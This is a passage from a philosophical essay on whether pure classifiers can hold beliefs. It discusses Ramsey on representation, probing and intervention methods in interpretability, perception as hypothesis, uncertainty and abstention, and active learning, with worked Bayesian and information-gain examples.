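The philosopher William Ramsey thinks that even a state the system uses may not deserve the name "representation". In *Demands on a representational theory*, the first chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered*, he compares representations in cognitive science to celestial spheres. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the spheres explained why the stars kept their relative positions while circling the Earth. Copernicus proposed that the Earth rotates instead, so nothing was needed to hold the stars in place, but astronomers kept the spheres for decades. Ramsey believes something similar happened when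 researchers moved from symbol-processing theories of the mind to neural networks. Representations helped explain the mind in the older theories, but in many of the newer ones, he complains, the word means little more than an inner state that has effects.

One of Ramsey's main targets is the receptor notion, on which a state represents dogs because dogs reliably activate it. By that standard, the firing pin of a gun represents the finger on the trigger, since pulling the trigger reliably moves the pin and the pin makes the gun go off. But the pin is a relay, and thinking of it as a representation doesn't help anyone understand the gun. In *Tacit representation and its problems*, Ramsey (2007) sees no explanatory benefit in treating a network's internal relays as representations either. He counts a state as a representation only if what it stands for helps explain how the system works.

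The dog pattern has a better claim to represent something than the firing pin does. Only one kind of push moves the pin, but very different pictures of dogs activate the pattern, including pictures not used in training. The only short explanation of why these pictures activate it is that they show dogs. Ramsey could answer that this explains what activates the pattern but not what the pattern does next. Once active, it raises a number, and the arithmetic is the same whatever the pattern stands for.

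*Representation Re-construed* defends the receptor notion by restricting it to systems that people construe as organisms. This excludes guns, but it makes a classifier's status depend on whether people choose to see it as something like an organism. Ward (2026) addresses Ramsey's challenge for states that direct a system towards an outcome, and proposes that attributing content to these states is useful when they can bring about the outcome through different sorts of behaviour. This is close to Bennett's unity condition. Ward's proposal is about goals, but if a similar condition held for states that describe the world, the dog pattern would fail it.

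If Ramsey is right, the argument should not have included the concession that classifiers have representations. It would be no weaker without that concession, because a mere relay is even less plausible as a belief than a representation is.

### How researchers tell whether a network uses information

To find out what information a network contains, researchers often train a probe, a second and usually very simple classifier that predicts some property from the network's activations. They might record the activations for thousands of photographs, label each photograph "facing left" or "facing right", and train the probe on these pairs. If the probe does well on new photographs, the activations carry information about direction. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe's success does not show that the network depends on that information, which may be left over from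 earlier processing and play no part in later layers.

To test whether a network uses the information its activations carry, researchers have to alter those activations. In an interchange intervention, for example, they run the network on a photograph of a dog and save part of its activity. Then they run it on a photograph of a cat, replace the corresponding activity with the saved activity, and see whether the "dog" score rises. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends this method because probes cannot measure causal properties.

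Researchers used both methods on Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without receiving a picture of the board. Probes could decode from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. But as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, the probes might have been working out the board from information that Othello-GPT itself did not use. So the researchers edited the activations so that they represented a different board, and the predicted moves changed to match. This is strong evidence that the network uses its record of the board.

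Probes do not always find information that the network uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes conflicting results from language networks. One team used probes to adjust a network's activations and concluded that probes can identify features the network relies on. Another team removed information such as parts of speech and concluded that a probe's high accuracy does not guarantee that the network uses what the probe has found.

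Even interventions can mislead if researchers interpret the activations too freely. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that receives two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. A natural guess is that the network works out whether each pair matches and then compares the answers. Researchers found these steps in the network, but only after mathematically rotating a layer's activations, because the information was spread across many units. Rotation is a modest change, but Geiger and colleagues also describe a proof that if researchers may translate the activations in any way they like, then under fairly weak conditions every network that solves a task carries out every algorithm for solving it. As with the result of McGregor and colleagues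 about beliefs and goals, the claim that a network carries out an algorithm is informative only if one limits which interpretations count.

Interventions show that a state makes a difference, but this does not answer Ramsey, because jamming a firing pin also changes what the gun does. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) also requires that the system's operations on a state be sensitive to what the state is about. Following earlier work by Harding, Geiger and colleagues require that a representation carry information, that the system use this information for its task, and that the representation be capable of being wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the last requirement, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success and failure.

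Whether a system can register its own errors matters a great deal for belief, even if error is not a good test for representation. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* observes that a cat classifier errs relative to our understanding of the task, much as a false sentence in Wikipedia misrepresents the world only through its readers. When a classifier labels a husky "wolf", an engineer can see the mistake, but no state of the network conflicts with any other. A system that treated "wolf" as a hypothesis could find out for itself that something was wrong.

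### What it takes to treat a state as a conjecture

A state serves as a hypothesis for a system when the system uses it to predict something it has not yet checked, compares the prediction with what it finds, and changes the state according to the result. The change must also affect what the system does afterwards. This definition does not require language or consciousness, so an animal or a machine could satisfy it.

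The idea that perception works like this is much older than machine learning. The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz thought that seeing involves unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. In *The Facts in Perception* (1878), he wrote that each movement we make that changes how objects look is an experiment that tests whether we have understood how they are arranged in space. Someone who takes a shape on the table to be a mug, with its handle out of sight, expects the handle to appear when she leans to one side. If it doesn't, she learns that the object isn't quite as she took it to be.

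The psychologist Richard Gregory developed the comparison with science in *Perceptions as Hypotheses* (1980). He argued that perceptions go beyond sensory data, just as scientific hypotheses go beyond measurements, and that they support predictions about what the senses have not yet supplied. We see a table as having a back and an underside, though only its front and top reflect light into our eyes. The Necker cube, a drawing of a wire cube with no depth cues, seems to flip between two orientations because nothing on the page favours either. Gregory also listed differences, such as that a perception is about particular objects from one point of view, while a scientific hypothesis can be general and abstract.

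The hollow-mask illusion, one of Gregory's favourites, shows that serving as a hypothesis is not enough to make something a belief. The inside of a hollow mask looks like an ordinary face that sticks out, even to someone who knows it is hollow. If she comes close and looks with both eyes, the illusion usually breaks down. Her perception responds to further evidence from her eyes but hardly at all to what she knows, and we would say she believed all along that the mask was hollow. This is consistent with premise 2, which makes serving as a hypothesis only one part of a belief's role.

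Neither Helmholtz's observer nor Gregory's needs to plan anything, but Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) describes creatures that use hypotheses to choose between actions. Dennett begins with what he calls Darwinian creatures, whose behaviour is fixed. Natural selection kills off those with worse designs. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures try out actions in thought first, so they need an inner model of their surroundings that is accurate enough to rule out some bad moves. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our hypotheses die in our stead.

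A Popperian squirrel that imagines jumping to a thin branch and expects it to break can reject the idea without falling. It checks its conjecture against information it already has, which the definition allows. A finished classifier is closer to a Darwinian creature, because its way of responding is fixed and the process that selected it is over.

In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) propose defining mental representations as falsifiable memory patterns because they find the causal and functional accounts common among neuroscientists and engineers inadequate. By this definition, a dog pattern that nothing could count against might not be a mental representation. The argument about belief can reach the same conclusion with a looser definition of "representation".

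Research on AI agents shows why a definition has to cover what happens after a system makes a guess. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) scores agents' steps and counts any revisable claim or current best guess about the answer as a hypothesis. A classifier's label also looks like a best guess, so only the word "revisable" can exclude it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent left to plan for itself proposed hypotheses, tested them and gathered evidence, but never explicitly stated a belief and updated it. It may still have revised its views without saying so, since the evidence could affect which hypothesis it proposed next. The definition requires only a revision that makes a difference, whether or not the system reports it.

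### A worked example

Suppose a camera is pointed at a garden gate. An animal faces the camera, and a classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.7. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can treat this score as a probability. The other animals that visit are mostly rabbits, guinea pigs and similar animals whose tails hardly show.

If "dog" serves as a hypothesis, it has consequences for what the camera will see when the animal turns sideways. A dog seen from the side shows a tail with probability 0.9, since some dogs have docked tails or tuck them in. Any other visitor shows one with probability 0.3. Before the animal turns, a system with this information can work out that it should expect a tail with probability 0.72, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of "dog" for each result:

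| Side view | Dog and this result | Not a dog and this result | New probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.63 ÷ 0.72 = 0.875 |
| No tail | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.07 ÷ 0.28 = 0.25 |

Seeing a tail raises the probability of "dog" from 0.7 to 0.875, and seeing none lowers it to 0.25. The drop is larger because the hypothesis made a tail likely, so a missing tail is more surprising. Averaged over both results, the new probability is still 0.7 (0.72 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.25), so the side view should be informative but should not, on average, favour "dog".

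The system uses the resulting figure as its starting point for the next observation, such as a bark. If the system also controls a pet door, it might open the door at 0.875 and keep it shut at 0.25.

A pure classifier outputs 0.7 and does nothing more with it. It has no expectation about the side view that a tail or its absence could contradict. The user can give it a second photograph and write a program that combines the two results by Bayes' rule, but then the hypothesis belongs to the larger system, which stores the 0.7 and updates it using an estimate of how often dogs show their tails.

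A harder case is a classifier that takes both photographs as a single input. With enough training examples, it could learn to return 0.875 when the side view shows a tail and 0.25 when it doesn't. These answers are correct, and the network is still a pure classifier because it has no influence on what it receives next. The outputs alone don't show whether it has a hypothesis, because it might treat the front and side views as one large pattern, in which case it never had a state that started at 0.7 and then changed.

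But the network might also process the front view first, form a provisional "dog" state, use it to predict the side view, and correct the state if the side view doesn't match. Some neural networks do pass predictions between their layers and use the errors to adjust their activity. Researchers could test for this by altering the provisional state. If the network's prediction about the side view changed as a result, that would be good evidence that the state was serving as a hypothesis, at least for a fraction of a second.

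Premise 3 is therefore too sweeping. It holds for an ordinary image classifier, where signals run once from pixels to scores, but the definition of a pure classifier does not rule out hypotheses within a single pass. A defender of the argument can concede this without weakening the argument much. Such a hypothesis would vanish as soon as the network returned its label, and it would still prompt no questions and guide no action, so it would play only a small part of the role that premise 1 requires.

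### Whether training already tests a hypothesis

In learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples succeeds, a hypothesis is a function from inputs to labels. Every setting of a classifier's weights gives one such function, and together these functions make up the hypothesis class. Training searches this class for a function that makes few errors on the examples. Engineers then test the chosen function on photographs they kept out of training. The classifier therefore seems to be a hypothesis that has survived many tests, which would make premise 3 false.

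Engineers do test the classifier, and it is possible to calculate how strong the evidence from a test is. Suppose the classifier gets 50 of 1,000 held-back photographs wrong, and the 1,000 are a random sample of the photographs it will classify in use. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, the error rate in a test of this size is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true rate at least 95% of the time. The engineers can therefore be fairly confident that the classifier will be wrong on less than 10% of new photographs. If it had got 300 wrong, they would have revised it.

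However, this tests the whole function. The hypothesis is something like "these weights label photographs of this kind correctly at least nine times out of ten", whereas the candidate belief is "there is a dog in this picture". A thousand successes on other photographs give the user a reason to trust the label on this one, but they don't give the network a way to check it.

The network only produces scores, and others test them. The training program corrects the weights, and people decide when the results are good enough. In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg (2024) note that supposedly theory-free learning depends on many decisions by its designers, including which data to use, what to measure and which outputs to value. They call these decisions "mini-theories". A factory may test every thermometer it makes against water at a known temperature, but this testing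 does not give the thermometers hypotheses about the water.

A critic can reply that this draws the boundary unfairly. A person's beliefs are still hers when they are revised by processes that strengthen and weaken connections in her brain, because those processes are part of her. By the same reasoning, we could count the network and its training program as one system. That system produces a probability for each label, compares the probabilities with the correct label and changes its weights when the probabilities are poor. It comes close to treating its current weights as a hypothesis about how pictures and labels go together.

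This is a good reply, and it shows that the definition of a hypothesis applies to some ordinary machine learning. But it changes the subject from the finished classifier to a system that is still learning. The comparison with a person also works only until engineers freeze the weights, because a person can still revise her beliefs after she starts using them. A classifier that kept learning while in use would be a different case, and would have to be judged by how its later behaviour changed.

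### Felin and Holweg on beliefs that run ahead of the data

The hypotheses in the tail example began with evidence, since the system already had a front view of the animal. Felin and Holweg are more interested in people who believe something before they have good evidence for it, or even when the evidence points the other way. They call this a data-belief asymmetry. Psychologists usually treat it as a bias, but Felin and Holweg think it is essential to new knowledge because some beliefs are "in search of data". A person who holds such a belief can work out which experiments would support it and then run them.

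Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that human flight was impossible because no bird heavier than about 50 pounds could fly. Lord Kelvin had no faith in it either, and the pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896. Someone who matched her beliefs to the available evidence and expert opinion would have agreed with LeConte. Wilbur Wright, who described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible", instead broke the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. He and his brother looked for evidence on each, and flew in 1903.

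Felin and Holweg contrast this with AI, which they regard as backward-looking. They imagine a language model in 1633 trained on everything published until then. If asked about Galileo, it would label his view that the Earth moves around the Sun delusional, because nearly all the texts put the Earth at the centre. It could not use a telescope to check.

They admit that they picked the flight example to suit their case. Many beliefs that go beyond the data are wrong, and they concede that it is hard to tell beforehand which ones. Their account conflicts with premise 2 less than it seems to. If a hypothesis is something that one revises when expectations fail, the Wrights' refusal to give up looks like a failure to treat their belief as one. But the Wrights kept the general belief that flight was possible while revising many specific beliefs. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than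 they had calculated, they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of different wing shapes.

Several scholars replied in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate. Felipe Csaszar objects that humans too learn only from past experience. He expects AI to produce new ideas by searching huge numbers of possibilities, having several AI agents challenge one another, and combining language models with other kinds of model. Karim Lakhani points out that the Wrights built on 30 years of earlier aviation research, and says most innovation recombines what people already know. He accepts that AI lacks causal reasoning, but thinks the fair comparison is with fallible human experts, who rarely reason in a purely causal way.

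Felin restates his position in the same debate, citing language models that researchers in Zurich trained only on texts from before cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. He maintains that such models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports a small experiment that comes closer to the Galileo case. A model with 110 million parameters, trained on texts that put the Earth at the centre, occasionally produced fragments close to the idea that the Earth moves. These fragments do not amount to reasoning one's way to Galileo's view, and the experiment does not show what larger models could do.

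An earlier reply, *A Review of "Theory Is All You Need" by Felin and Holwig*, tells a language model to play a creative scientist and gets it to defend the idea that tables might be conscious. This shows that a model can state a view against the consensus, but not that it holds the view in Felin and Holweg's sense, since they measure the strength of a belief by how likely someone is to act on it. The reviewer agrees that a model that cannot act on its surroundings cannot produce new knowledge about them, but sees no reason why a model that predicts words could not also learn to choose experiments.

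Later results support the reviewer. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, an agent built on a language model arrived at general rules and confirmed them by predicting the preferred structures of compositions it had not yet examined. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that humans have so far specified the kinds of experiment from which these systems choose. This limits how original the systems can be, but they can still test a conjecture. Felin and Holweg's general claim that AI cannot go beyond its training data is therefore too strong.

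Their argument is stronger against pure classifiers. Felin cites a study of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and other predictive tools to help choose investments. These investors backed more start-ups that resembled past successes and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became major successes. A classifier that gives an unusual start-up a low score cannot set up a trial to check that score, whereas an investor who doubts the start-up can fund a small pilot project and change her mind if it goes well.

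## Posing questions: curiosity, uncertainty and active learning

An investor who funds a pilot project is trying to find something out. Under Premise 2, part of a belief's role is to prompt such inquiries. A system could revise its conjectures perfectly in response to evidence without ever seeking it. A pure classifier doesn't seek evidence, but engineers have long built machine learning systems that choose their own training examples, and these systems are the basis of the first technical reply to the argument.

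### What posing a question requires

Rosa distinguishes beliefs from questioning attitudes, which are states that have a question as their content, such as wondering which planet is the largest. In his example, Maria, a young pupil, knows that the solar system has eight planets but hasn't learned any of their names. When her teacher asks which is the largest, she understands the question and is uncertain of the answer. Yet she has no degree of confidence that it is Jupiter, because she has never heard of Jupiter. A classifier, by contrast, has a number for every answer on its list but no obvious state that represents the question.

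Philosophers have traditionally treated curiosity as a desire for knowledge. On that view, a curious monkey needs some idea of what knowing is, and whether monkeys have one is controversial. Peter Carruthers argued in 2018 that curiosity is simpler. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, describe it as a motivating state, like fear, with content such as "where the food is". It directly triggers behaviour that tends to supply an answer, such as approaching or looking more closely, and it normally lasts until the animal forms a belief that answers the question. Ignorance causes this state, but the animal need not represent its own ignorance. For example, a hungry bird that searches its memory for a food store and finds nothing simply starts to forage.

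Much of their evidence comes from creatures that few people credit with thoughts about their own minds. Pigeons will accept a smaller reward in exchange for an early signal of whether food is coming, even though the signal doesn't make food any more likely. Ten-month-old infants who have seen an object apparently pass through a solid wall will bang it on a surface, while infants who have seen an object hang in mid-air will drop it repeatedly. The infants' behaviour is stronger evidence because each action suits a different question, whether the object is solid or whether it falls, and general excitement about a surprising object would not explain that difference.

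*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* gives a reason to doubt that animals need states with questions as their content. A young rat explores a new maze less and less as it learns the layout, whereas a question such as "what is around here?" seems to be either answered or not. On this theory, a signal of ignorance makes investigative actions attractive, and learning gradually weakens the signal. On another account (Proust 2019), animals can pursue and monitor informational goals without representing their mental states as mental states.

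The argument about classifiers doesn't need to choose between these theories. Its premise need only require a state that arises when the system lacks a particular piece of information and that tends to make the system seek it. If the premise required states with questions as their contents, and the motoric theory is right, it would rule out beliefs in rats for a reason that has little to do with belief.

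Seeking information need not involve speech. The philosopher Friedman (2026), in a draft of *the interrogative structure of inquiry*, compares two ways of finding out whether a book is in the library: asking the librarian and searching the shelves. She argues that both are ways of asking the question, because the inquirer makes contact with a source of information and acts to get the answer from it. Putting on gloves for the cold walk there is part of the inquiry in a broad sense, but it is not a way of investigating whether the book is in the library. If the inquirer reaches the library and just relaxes in the lobby, the inquiry is hollow. Friedman accepts that this stretches the ordinary notion of asking, though Jaakko Hintikka had already described science as putting questions to nature.

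Philosophers disagree about whether inquiry requires action. Pautz (2015), in *Comments on Jane Friedman, "Inquiry and Belief"*, points out that on an earlier account of Friedman's, a person inquires just by having a questioning attitude, without any further mental or bodily act. *Intentions and Inquiry* (2025) holds instead that inquiry starts when someone intends to answer a question and acts on that intention. A pure classifier cannot inquire in this stricter sense, because nothing it does affects what it receives. On the earlier account, it could still inquire if it had a questioning attitude.

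*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* gives the example of a female chimpanzee who hears the second-ranking male threaten the top male. One group of her neurons represents the top male winning, and another represents the second-ranking male winning. Activity builds up in both, but each group suppresses the other, so neither becomes active enough to produce a prediction. This makes her curious, and she looks up. A classifier can be in a rather similar state when its scores for "dog" and "wolf" are too close to separate, but it outputs 0.5 for each instead of seeking more information.

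### When an output of 0.6 is uncertainty

Perhaps the tie is at least a state of uncertainty. Rosa distinguishes uncertainty in a system's information from uncertainty in the system itself. A person can have either without the other. Someone may be completely sure that there are intelligent aliens on a distant planet, though his evidence leaves the question open. Someone else may have conclusive evidence that he can learn Italian and still be uncertain whether he can.

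Rosa's machine example is a network that sorts product reviews into sincere and sarcastic. The people who labelled the training data disagreed about reviews containing "Thanks a lot", so the data are ambiguous. Despite this ambiguity, the network may label such a review "sincere" without any sign of doubt, in which case the network itself is not uncertain.

A network that outputs 0.6 for these reviews looks better, but the number may only reflect how the annotators split. If six annotators in ten chose "sincere", an output of 0.6 gives an average cross-entropy loss of 0.67, the lowest possible, while an output of 0.9 gives 0.98. Training therefore pushes the output towards 0.6. A network could represent the split accurately without having any state that works like doubt.

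Rosa finds a second kind of uncertainty in gaps in what a network has learned. Suppose a network that sorts animals into mammals and non-mammals labels some bears as mammals, but for other bears gives an output that means neither. He says this network is itself uncertain whether all bears are mammals. Its design must allow such an output, since a network that could only return 1 for "mammal" and 0 for "non-mammal" would classify every bear as one or the other. Rosa also requires that somebody designed the network to have a stance on the matter. Without this requirement, the network would also count as uncertain about where its user is.

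This directly challenges premise 3, because the uncertainty is in the network's weights and needs no larger system. Rosa thinks it also has the right effects, since uncertainty about bears in general causes uncertainty about particular bears. But being uncertain about bears in general seems to consist in giving these noncommittal outputs for some of them, and if so, it can't also explain those outputs. The uncertainty also doesn't lead the network to look for anything.

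Rosa is stricter about single outputs. An output of 0.6 can mean that a network is 60% confident of something, but the output has no further effects within the network. Rosa concludes that the output counts as real uncertainty only if the network belongs to a larger system that uses it as an uncertain agent would. The training program doesn't use it that way, because it calculates an error from 0.6 just as it does from any other output.

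Suppose instead that the larger system accepts as true anything to which its network gives more than 0.8. When the network outputs 0.85, the system draws inferences and acts as if the matter were settled. We might say that the system is uncertain but ignores its uncertainty, or that it isn't uncertain at all. Rosa prefers the second. Anyone who chooses the first has to explain when a whole system takes on the uncertainty of one of its parts, which is difficult if, for example, the system contains two networks and always follows the more confident one.

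Rosa admits that his choice has a drawback, since we can no longer criticise the system for ignoring its own uncertainty. We can still criticise it for ignoring the uncertainty in its information, so the drawback seems small. On his view, if the pet door from the earlier example opens whenever "dog" scores above 0.5, a score of 0.6 is no more a state of uncertainty than 0.99 is. But if the door stays shut at 0.6 while the system waits for a second photograph, the same score from the same network is part of a state of uncertainty.

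### A classifier that may abstain

Engineers can let a classifier decline to answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0.3 for declining. If the top label has probability *p*, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so the classifier should decline whenever *p* is below 0.7. It would therefore answer "don't know" for the photograph that scored 0.66 for "dog".

This system passes Rosa's test to some extent, because it treats 0.66 differently from 0.95 and declines to identify the animal when an uncertain agent would. But "don't know" is just another label and has no effect on which photograph comes next, so the system is still a pure classifier. If a vet then examines the animal, the vet, not the system, is asking what it is. Friedman (2024) argues that suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude. If she is right, a system that suspends judgment must have some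 state directed at the question, and declining to identify the animal isn't enough.

Macaques can do something very similar. In the standard experiment, a monkey has to judge, for example, which of two lines is longer. It gets a reward for a correct choice and a short, boring wait for a wrong one. It can also touch a symbol to skip to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the comparison gets harder, and some psychologists have taken this to show that they are aware of their own uncertainty.

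Carruthers and Williams give a simpler explanation: the monkeys estimate the risk of each choice. Capuchins made little adaptive use of the skip option when there were two items and a guess would succeed half the time. They began to use it when there were six items and a guess would succeed less than a fifth of the time. In a study of autistic and non-autistic adults, performance on a similar task was almost uncorrelated with the ability to judge one's own confidence. These results fit the risk explanation well, though they don't rule out a separate, implicit kind of self-monitoring. They also suggest that a macaque's skipping, by itself, is not very different from a classifier's abstaining.

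In another experiment, a macaque that knows food is in one of two places, but not which, will look before it chooses. So not knowing something can make a macaque skip a test in one situation and search in another, whereas the abstaining classifier can only skip. The macaque's behavior is what premise 1 would lead us to expect from a state with a systematic role.

Capuchins complicate the comparison because they tend to fail the looking test as well. Carruthers and Williams suggest that capuchins are curious but solve problems by trying everything quickly. This may be true, but it protects their theory from an awkward result and would be more convincing with independent evidence that capuchins fail because of haste.

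### How active learning works

Active learning, in which the learner chooses which data to have labelled or which experiment to run, gives a classifier a way to search. In the most common arrangement, the learner has a few labelled photographs and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It picks one from the pool, an annotator labels it, the training program updates the weights, and the cycle repeats. The learner can also construct a new example, such as an image nobody has photographed, and submit it for labelling.

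The simplest rule for choosing from a pool is uncertainty sampling, which picks the example whose label the current model finds hardest to predict. One common measure of this is entropy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The sum runs over the labels, and the result is in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A photograph with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 has an entropy of about 1.22 bits, while one with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has about 0.16 bits, so the learner would request a label for the first.

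A learner that chooses well which examples to have labelled can need far fewer labels. Suppose a camera takes 100 photographs of the garden gate, one a minute, as night falls. A person can make out the gate in every photograph up to a certain point and in none after it. The learner has to find that point, and there are 101 possibilities, because the gate could be visible in any number of the photographs from 0 to 100.

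The learner does best to start in the middle. If the gate is last visible in photograph 37, the learner can find this out with six labels by asking about photographs 50, 25, 37, 43, 40 and 38 in turn. It never needs more than seven, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities. A learner that receives labels in random order cannot be sure of the answer until it has labels for both 37 and 38, which takes about 67 labels on average and may take all 100. After seven random labels, about 22 possibilities remain on average.

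The example is favourable because it has a single boundary and an annotator who never makes mistakes. One wrong answer early on would send the learner to the wrong part of the sequence, and it would never find the boundary unless it rechecked earlier answers.

Uncertainty sampling has another weakness, which is that some questions have unpredictable answers that teach the learner nothing. Expected information gain avoids this. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, write it in a form equivalent to:

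EIG(*x*) = H[*p*(*y* | *x*)] − E_θ[H[*p*(*y* | *x*, θ)]]

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, and θ is whatever the learner is trying to find out. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain the learner would still be about the answer, on average, if it knew θ. The difference is how much the learner can expect the answer to reduce its uncertainty about θ.

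Suppose the learner has two models, A and B, considers them equally likely to be right, and wants to know which one is. It can ask for the label of one of three photographs:

| Photograph | "Dog" according to A | "Dog" according to B | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of A and B | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
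| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The average prediction is 0.5 each time, so uncertainty sampling ranks the photographs equally. But the label of the first would be equally likely under both models and so wouldn't help the learner choose between them, while the label of the third would eliminate one of them. The first case resembles Rosa's ambiguous reviews, and the third resembles a gap in what the learner knows. A single classifier's output of 0.5 doesn't distinguish these cases. To tell whether a question is worth asking, the learner needs several models or some other record of what it has yet to learn.

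The system can use the same formula to choose between different kinds of observation. At the garden gate, where "dog" started at 0.7, waiting for the side view has an expected information gain of about 0.26 bits. Suppose the system could instead listen for a minute, during which half of dogs bark and no other visitor does. Listening would have an expected gain of about 0.23 bits, so the system should wait for the side view.

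### Systems that choose their questions

A question that would help a learning system may make no sense to the person who has to answer it. In 1992 Eric Baum and Kevin Lang had a neural network learn to recognise handwritten characters by constructing images for people to label, but many of the images were blends of characters that the annotators could not recognise. The images lay near the boundary between two categories, where a label would have been most useful to the network, but they had no correct label. The network could not represent that its question was a bad one. Choosing from a pool of real images largely avoids this problem.

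Robots can pose questions by running physical experiments. In 2009, Ross King and his colleagues reported on Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast. Biologists knew that certain enzymes worked in yeast but not which genes produced them. Adam proposed candidate genes, grew strains that lacked them, and compared how fast the strains grew with different nutrients. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. King's group then confirmed some of the conclusions by hand. The group had also tested an earlier robot, in work published in 2004, and found that choosing experiments by how much they were expected to help eliminate hypotheses cost about a hundredth as much as choosing them at random.

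Adam is much harder to dismiss than the learner with a pool of photographs. It had a statement about a gene, derived an expectation about growth from it, and ran an experiment because the result would bear on that statement. This comes close to what Friedman means by asking the world.

Other systems choose where to look. In 2014 Volodymyr Mnih and his colleagues described a network that processes only a small part of an image in detail at a time and selects the next part itself. Its final output is a label, but it isn't a pure classifier, because its choices affect what it receives next. *Active inference and deep generative modeling for cognitive ultrasound* (van Sloun, 2024) applies a related idea to medical scanners. The scanner keeps a set of beliefs, in the statistical sense, about the patient's anatomy. It chooses sound pulses that should reduce its uncertainty, and updates the beliefs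 from the echoes. In van Sloun's model the pulses affect what the scanner observes but not the anatomy itself. His scanners have no preferences apart from gaining information, so they show that a system can gather evidence in a directed way without having any other goal.

Recent tests have used language models, which can put questions into words. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave six language models ten simulated scientific problems, including how dugongs grow and how people weigh a small reward now against a larger one later. Each model could run up to ten experiments per problem. The researchers compared the information expected from each experiment with that expected from the best of 100 random experiments. They also tested how well the model could predict new results, and whether its explanation helped a second model that had seen no data.

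GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments overall, but none of the models did well on every problem. Sometimes a model assumed too much at the start, for instance that a signal faded symmetrically around a central point, and did not revise the assumption after further experiments. Giving models background knowledge often made their predictions worse. On the problem about rewards, GPT-4o's errors grew as it gathered more data. Asking questions and revising conjectures are therefore separate abilities. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

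*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines a language model with a Bayesian method for choosing experiments, and tackles seven of the ten problems. It leaves out two in which another language model plays the human participants, arguing that these test how well an agent can draw out a language model's preferences rather than whether it can discover a mechanism. That concern is reasonable for any test in which one language model questions another.

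Choudhury and colleagues tested their method, BED-LLM, on the game of 20 Questions. The method has a language model list possible answers and discards any that conflict with what it has learned so far. The model then proposes several questions, and a program estimates the expected information gain of each and asks the best. In one illustration, "Is this person European?" has an expected gain of 0.80 bits because it divides the remaining candidates and has a clear answer for each. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an expected gain of only 0.01 bits. The answer is hard to predict, but knowing who the person is would barely help.

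The researchers tested six language models on 100 targets in each of three categories. GPT-4o guessed the animal in 45% of games when the researchers only told it to ask informative questions, and in 93% with BED-LLM. Its success rate rose from 45% to 86% for celebrities and from 34% to 64% for everyday things. The average gain across models and categories was 37 percentage points.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. When GPT-4o picked from the same candidate questions by its own judgment instead of the calculation, it guessed 70% of the animals. When the program made the calculation but didn't check the model's list of possible answers for conflicts, the rate fell to 25%, which is worse than using no method at all. Choosing questions by a good rule therefore helps little if the system loses track of what it has already learned.

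### Which system is inquiring

In most of these cases, the rule for choosing questions is outside the network that makes the predictions. In ordinary active learning, the classifier assigns class probabilities to each photograph in the pool, and a separate program calculates their entropy and sends the photograph with the highest entropy to an annotator. If someone deleted that program, the network would output the same probabilities. A defender of premise 3 can therefore say that active learning only puts the network inside a larger system that asks questions, and that the network itself still asks none.

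This is correct, and Rosa's view of uncertainty implies the same. But a person inquires using what their visual cortex supplies, and nobody thinks that the visual cortex itself inquires. If attributing a question to the whole system explains what the system does, the fact that a single part would have no questions by itself is not an objection.

We then need a way to decide what the whole system includes. In Friedman's library example, the librarian supplies the answer but is not the one inquiring. The annotator has the same role in active learning. An engineer who reviews the scores and decides what to label next is different, because the engineer turns uncertainty into a question each time. When a program does this unaided, the inquiring system is the network, the selection program and the training program together.

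The origin of a rule doesn't settle who uses it, so a critic can't show that the questions are the designer's just by pointing out that the designer chose the rule. On Carruthers's account, evolution shaped much of the behaviour that curiosity triggers in animals, and an infant doesn't choose to find surprising objects interesting. If an inherited rule can make an infant's questions its own, then supplying a rule isn't enough to make the questions the engineer's.

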